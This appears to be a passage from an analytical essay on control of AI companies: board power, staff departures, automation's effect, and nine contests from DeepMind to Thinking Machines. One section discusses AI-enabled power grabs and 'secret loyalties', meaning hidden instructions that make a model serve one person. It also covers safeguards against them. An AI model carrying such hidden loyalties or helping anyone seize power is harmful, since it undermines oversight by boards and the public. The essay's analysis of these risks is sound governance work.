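Developers increasingly use AI for work their researchers used to do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, compared with a few per cent in early 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate.

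OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to study. They also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

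An outside test also found that AI systems were better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and the models have improved since. Still, a developer that lost its experienced researchers might be able to run plenty of experiments but have nobody who could tell which results to trust.

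Automation changes the dismissal rule by reducing the damage from a mass departure. In the starting case, the company would gain 8 from a dismissal if nobody followed the executive out and lose 60 from a mass departure, so dismissal was worthwhile only if the chance of a mass departure was below 13.3 per cent. If AI could do half of the departing staff's work, the loss would fall to 30 and the limit would double to 26.7 per cent.

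| Case | Loss from a mass departure | Dismissal pays if its chance is below | Gain if its chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 13.3% | −4 |
| AI does half of what the leavers did | 30 | 26.7% | +2 |
| The few remaining researchers are essential | 80 | 10% | −8 |

Automation might also make staff less likely to leave. If rival developers need fewer researchers too, they will make fewer attractive offers, and nobody could promise jobs to a whole company as Microsoft did. A chief executive with a loyal staff would then have less to threaten the directors with, and they would keep the computers, the models and the contracts.

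### Who the AI systems obey

Staff would also lose the power to refuse a chief executive's orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the government. Some of those people may refuse, which has stopped or discouraged many attempts. A leader who can replace them with obedient AI systems faces fewer refusals.

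Davidson and his colleagues write mainly about someone taking over a country, but they count the heads of AI companies among the people who might be able to. The same reasoning applies to less dramatic decisions. To skip a safety test today, a chief executive needs engineers who will release the model anyway, and any of them could object or tell the directors. Murati sent a model for review despite what Altman had told her. An AI system in her position might have followed his instructions.

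Automation therefore favours whoever the AI systems obey, which may not be the board. If the directors can change who instructs those systems, they can dismiss a chief executive and carry on with the research. If only the chief executive and a few allies can do so, they will be able to continue without the staff and may be able to shut the directors out too.

AI systems might also refuse harmful orders. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train them to refuse to help anyone seize power, and propose checking for secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions that make a model serve one person. These safeguards depend on several people being able to inspect the models and on no one being able to change them alone. A board could require this without understanding much about how the models work.

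### The people who are left

The researchers who remain may become more important as AI takes over the rest of the work. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) explains why, using a model in which a product is made in several steps and a mistake at any one of them can ruin it. Someone who seldom makes mistakes is therefore worth more when the other steps go well.

Suppose a training run succeeds only if all ten of its steps go right, and people get each step right 90 per cent of the time. If the skilled researcher at the last step leaves and her replacement gets it right only half the time, the run's chance of success falls from about 35 per cent to 19. Now suppose AI takes over the other nine steps and gets each right 99 per cent of the time. Losing her then lowers the chance of success from about 82 per cent to 46, a drop more than twice as large, even though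 her job is the same.

A small group can also agree to leave much more easily than a large one. Five researchers who know how to supervise the automated work could decide in one conversation, without a public letter or months of organising, and a rival could afford to hire all of them. The last row of the table may therefore understate the risk, because it increases the loss from a mass departure but keeps the probability at 20 per cent.

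On the other hand, directors can get to know five people. They can ask each of them about safety, pay them well to stay through a change of chief executive and make sure that others are learning their work. OpenAI's directors could hardly have done this with 770 employees over a weekend. Even with five, directors would need to start before a dispute, while the chief executive still had no reason to object.

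Developers now seem to be between these cases. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, but people choose the research questions and check the answers, which is the work outsiders would find hardest to take over. The cost of losing a whole team has therefore probably fallen less than the figures on code suggest. It could fall quickly once AI systems can both carry out research and judge it, because judgment would no longer be the scarce step in Kremer's model.

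## How often formal controllers have lost

Altman's return to OpenAI is the best-known contest over an AI company, so people tend to generalise from it, but several other contests ended differently. A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing and describing contests, so that it doesn't give a brief, dramatic one more weight than one in which one side quietly refused for years.

The comparison covers cases in which someone tried to change who controlled an AI company, or took its leading people elsewhere, and the outcome became public. For each case, the table further down records:

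- who held the legal right to decide
- who could leave, and where they could go
- who controlled the money and computing power
- who got what they wanted
- what the losing side received

A formal controller "held" if it got its way on the disputed question, even if it lost a lot in the process. It "gave way" if it reversed its decision under pressure, and "sold" if it let people leave in return for money. The rule excludes disputes over particular contracts. It also excludes Nvidia, whose board reversed itself over Jensen Huang, because Nvidia mainly makes chips.

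### Google's refusal to let DeepMind go

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. DeepMind's founders thought they could develop AI responsibly only at a distance from Google's commercial interests. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, the founders asked for DeepMind to become a separate company within the group. Alphabet's executives refused, because they considered AI too important and DeepMind had no customer except Google.

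DeepMind's founders kept trying to break away from Google, and they told staff about their plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards independence. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

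Google owned DeepMind outright, along with the computers it used. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics chips, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for its Go-playing program. Sutskever worked for a competitor, so his figures are rough. DeepMind's accounts show that it has spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on running costs, about ten times Hoffman's pledge.

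The terms of the sale also discouraged the founders from leaving at first. Google had promised them further payments tied to DeepMind's performance, an arrangement that ended in March 2019, according to Sifted. Hassabis's stake of about 21 per cent would have been worth about $136 million at the reported price. He stayed after the payments ended and after Google's final refusal, so money alone did not keep him there. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put him in charge of the combined unit.

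Hassabis gave up that job in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory without the title of chief executive and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to California. Google denied this, and Hassabis wrote that the decision was his own. The table leaves this change out because outsiders cannot tell whether there was a contest.

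Google has kept control but lost some senior researchers. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Google's shares then fell by as much as 7 per cent in a day, according to Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*. When the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August to start a company with several colleagues, Google used its wealth to keep a stake in the venture, arranging to invest in it and supply its computing power.

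### Elon Musk's bid for OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 55 employees, and Musk was its co-chair and an important donor. Its researchers had realised that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wanted to expand their cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. He thought this would cost at most $12 million, plus up to $6 million a year to run. OpenAI says its leaders and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company to raise larger sums later.

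They then disagreed about who would control it. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection may favor the company, but Musk's own words are fairly clear. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to between 12 and 16 members, which would reduce his influence to about a quarter. According to OpenAI, he also wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive.

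Greg Brockman and Sutskever almost accepted Musk's plan, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that it could leave him with absolute control over AGI. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Six years later, Sutskever was one of the directors who gave way when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave.

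Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in his place. Musk then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, but the staff did not want to work there. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

Musk could withhold money but had no legal right to take control. His threat failed largely because OpenAI still needed only millions of dollars and could find another donor. He later turned down shares in OpenAI's commercial arm. His lawsuit, which failed in May 2026, also sought to dismantle that arm and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Ruwitch (2026).

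### How Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

According to TIME, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president for research, wrote most of the charter that committed OpenAI to developing AI safely. He and the colleagues who founded Anthropic with him in 2021 are not known to have asked OpenAI's board to replace Altman. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit after concluding that voice would not work.

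OpenAI's directors kept their authority, the company's models and its agreement with Microsoft. The people who left to found Anthropic had to start again without the backing of a large cloud company. They raised $124 million in 2021, mostly from wealthy individuals, and $580 million the following year. That was enough to train competitive models then, but it would cover only a small part of Anthropic's computing bills now.

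By leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders also gained formal authority. They could choose the new company's legal form, and its executives picked the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, anxious investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, which was a fairly safe answer at the time because the trust was not due to gain the right to elect a majority of directors until November 2024.

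OpenAI's directors kept control of the company but lost its research leaders, who built its strongest competitor. Whether this counts as a defeat for the directors depends on which they wanted to keep.

### Companies that sold their teams

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. The start-up's board has to approve the licence, so its formal controllers have a choice, but they often have no good option.

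Suppose a start-up is worth $1 billion with its team and $200 million without it. A large company offers $600 million for a non-exclusive licence and jobs for the team. If the investors accept, they have $800 million, counting the fee and what remains of the start-up. If they refuse and the team leaves anyway, they have $200 million. They will probably accept, though they would rather keep the team. The buyer pays because a licence protects it from claims that the new employees brought trade secrets, and because founders are reluctant to leave their investors with nothing.

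The first prominent example was Inflection, a chatbot developer that Suleyman founded with Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan after leaving Google. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, it paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Investors were to receive 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in, a modest return on a company they had valued at $4 billion nine months earlier. They also kept their shares in what remained of Inflection, which continued under a new chief executive, selling AI services to businesses.

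Character.AI's investors did better, because an August 2024 deal with Google bought them out at about two and a half times the previous year's valuation. Shazeer had left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had worked on, and co-founded Character.AI to build his own. In the deal, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and hired Shazeer, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of the company's 130 employees. The remaining staff reportedly ended up owning most of the company, which stopped training its own large models. Shazeer left Google again less than two years later, this time for OpenAI.

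Windsurf, which makes software that helps programmers write code, had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. The sale lapsed in July 2025, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a licence to that technology and hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and about 40 others. Roughly half the money reportedly went to investors and half to the people Google hired.

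About 250 employees stayed behind, and many initially expected to receive little or nothing. Three days later, another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf for a reported $250 million and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. The two payments totaled nearly as much as OpenAI had offered, but a much larger part went to a few dozen people. Within weeks Cognition had dismissed about 30 of the employees and offered the others money to leave.

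### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati had unusually strong formal authority at Thinking Machines, the AI company she founded after leaving OpenAI. Press reports in 2025 said her board vote outweighed those of all the other directors combined. In January 2026 she used her authority to dismiss Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. The dismissal stood, but several colleagues also left.

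Two days before Murati dismissed Zoph, he and two others had asked for him to have more say in decisions, and she had asked why he had not been doing his job, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account in The Independent. Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring Zoph and Luke Metz, both co-founders, and Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the team. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive responsible, said that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns and had been working on the hires for weeks. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Simo also told staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he might leave.

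If Simo's account is right, Murati dismissed someone who was probably about to leave anyway. If Murati's is right, she accepted losing valuable colleagues to remove someone for misconduct. Both could be partly true.

At least two more researchers left that week. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mainly about money, and suggested that Simo may also have wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising. Thinking Machines had been discussing new investment at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Information. Kahn and Goldman add that new developers struggle to get as many chips as established ones, which makes them less attractive to researchers.

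In July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Murati's company within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said the role was harming her health and soon rejoined OpenAI, so her departure is not evidence of a dispute. Murati stayed in charge. In June she had argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to Dina's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026). Her own company's voting rules, however, placed few checks on her.

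### Nine contests compared

| Contest | Who held the legal right | Who could leave, and where | Who had money and computing power | Result | What the losing side received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's bid for independence, 2015–21 | Google, the owner | The founders, with a $1 billion pledge | Google | Google held | Payments from the 2014 sale |
| Musk's bid for OpenAI, 2017–18 | The nonprofit's board | Researchers, to other laboratories | Musk and other donors | The board held | Nothing; Musk later declined shares |
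| Founding of Anthropic, 2020–21 | OpenAI's board | The founders, to their own company | Microsoft, behind OpenAI; private investors, behind the founders | The board held but lost the team | Nothing for the lost team |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Nearly all staff, to Microsoft | Microsoft | The board gave way | Nothing known |
| Inflection, 2024 | Its board and investors | Most staff, to Microsoft | Microsoft | The board sold | Investors: 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
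| Character.AI, 2024 | Its board and investors | Founders and about 30 staff, to Google | Google | The board sold | Investors: about 2.5 times the 2023 valuation |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | The nonprofit's board, supervised by two attorneys general | Not an important threat | Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors | Compromise: the nonprofit kept control, investors got a conventional company | The Foundation: a 26% stake |
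| Windsurf, 2025 | Its board and investors | The chief executive and about 40 staff, to Google | Google | The board sold | Investors: about $1.2 billion; other staff: a share of Cognition's payment |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | Murati | Zoph and colleagues, to OpenAI | Investors, but OpenAI had more | Murati held but lost much of the team | Jobs at OpenAI |

Formal controllers clearly gave way in only one of the nine contests. They lost four if selling under pressure also counts as losing, and six if losing a leading team counts too. The claim that they tend to lose therefore depends on a broad definition of losing, which can include cases where a board kept all its legal rights.

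### Which views fit the results

Most of the cases in the table fit the view that suppliers decide. The side with the most computing power got what it wanted in the DeepMind case, in Altman's return and in the three licence-and-hire deals. Hart and Moore's account of ownership explains the DeepMind case particularly well, since Google could deny the founders access to the machines they needed.

Musk's defeat and the founding of Anthropic are harder to explain by the power of suppliers. Both happened when a few million to a few hundred million dollars could pay for competitive research, so a supporter of the theory could say that suppliers had not yet become powerful. That is plausible, but it adjusts the theory after the results are known. A better test would be whether a leading team that left a frontier developer now could succeed without a large company behind it.

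Staff power explains why Anthropic's founders could leave, why investors accepted licence-and-hire deals and why Murati lost so many colleagues. DeepMind is hard to explain this way, because its founders had rare skills, were widely admired and were united, yet failed to win independence in years of trying. Windsurf also suggests that only the most sought-after staff have this power, since a few dozen people had offers from Google while the other 250 depended on a second buyer appearing.

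If executives can make their own removal too damaging, Altman's return is easy to understand. Hassabis, who was as closely identified with his company as Altman was with OpenAI, kept his job for years but could not get his way. This fits theories of entrenchment, which predict that such a manager will keep his job, not that he will win every argument with the owner.

The view that mission boards are weak supervisors fits Altman's return and the restructuring, in which OpenAI's board itself proposed giving up the nonprofit's control. It fits Musk's defeat less well, since a young nonprofit turned down a donor it needed. But the most effective objectors, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI every day and were better informed than a part-time director would be.

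None of the nine contests tested whether a trust with secure powers could defeat a company's managers. Attorneys general, not trustees, preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The table is also weak evidence on whether founder control protects the mission, because none of the contests was fought over a founder's refusal to release a dangerous product. The Thinking Machines case shows only that a founder with secure votes can still lose much of her team.

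### Contests that outsiders never see

Nine cases are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, one clear defeat in nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to about 48 per cent. The cases are also neither random nor independent, since four concern OpenAI, and Hoffman and Suleyman each took part in more than one. Adding Nvidia would double the number of clear reversals.

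Publicity probably makes defeats look more common than they are. Employees rarely call a journalist when an owner refuses a chief executive's request and the chief executive accepts the decision. Suppose formal controllers lose 20 contests in 100, and journalists learn about 90 per cent of the defeats but only 20 per cent of the victories. The public would then hear of 18 defeats and 16 victories, and might conclude that controllers lose more often than they win.

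Executives also avoid asking for things they expect the board to refuse. George Priest and Benjamin Klein described a similar problem with lawsuits in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). People usually settle when both sides can see who would win, so the cases that reach trial tend to be close. Under some simplifying assumptions, each side wins about half of them, whatever the legal standard. If contests inside companies work the same way, the results of open fights reveal little about a board's everyday power.

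The absence of an open contest can hide defeats as well as victories for formal controllers. A board that wants to dismiss its chief executive but expects the staff to revolt may never try. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he thought a majority of the board would be willing to do it. If the board's membership had not changed, Altman would have kept his job without a contest, and an outsider might have assumed that the directors were satisfied with him.

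Much of the detailed evidence about OpenAI's internal disputes became public because Musk sued. No comparable lawsuit has opened the records of Google's talks with DeepMind, so a count of known contests covers companies whose founders fought in court better than those whose owners prevailed in private.
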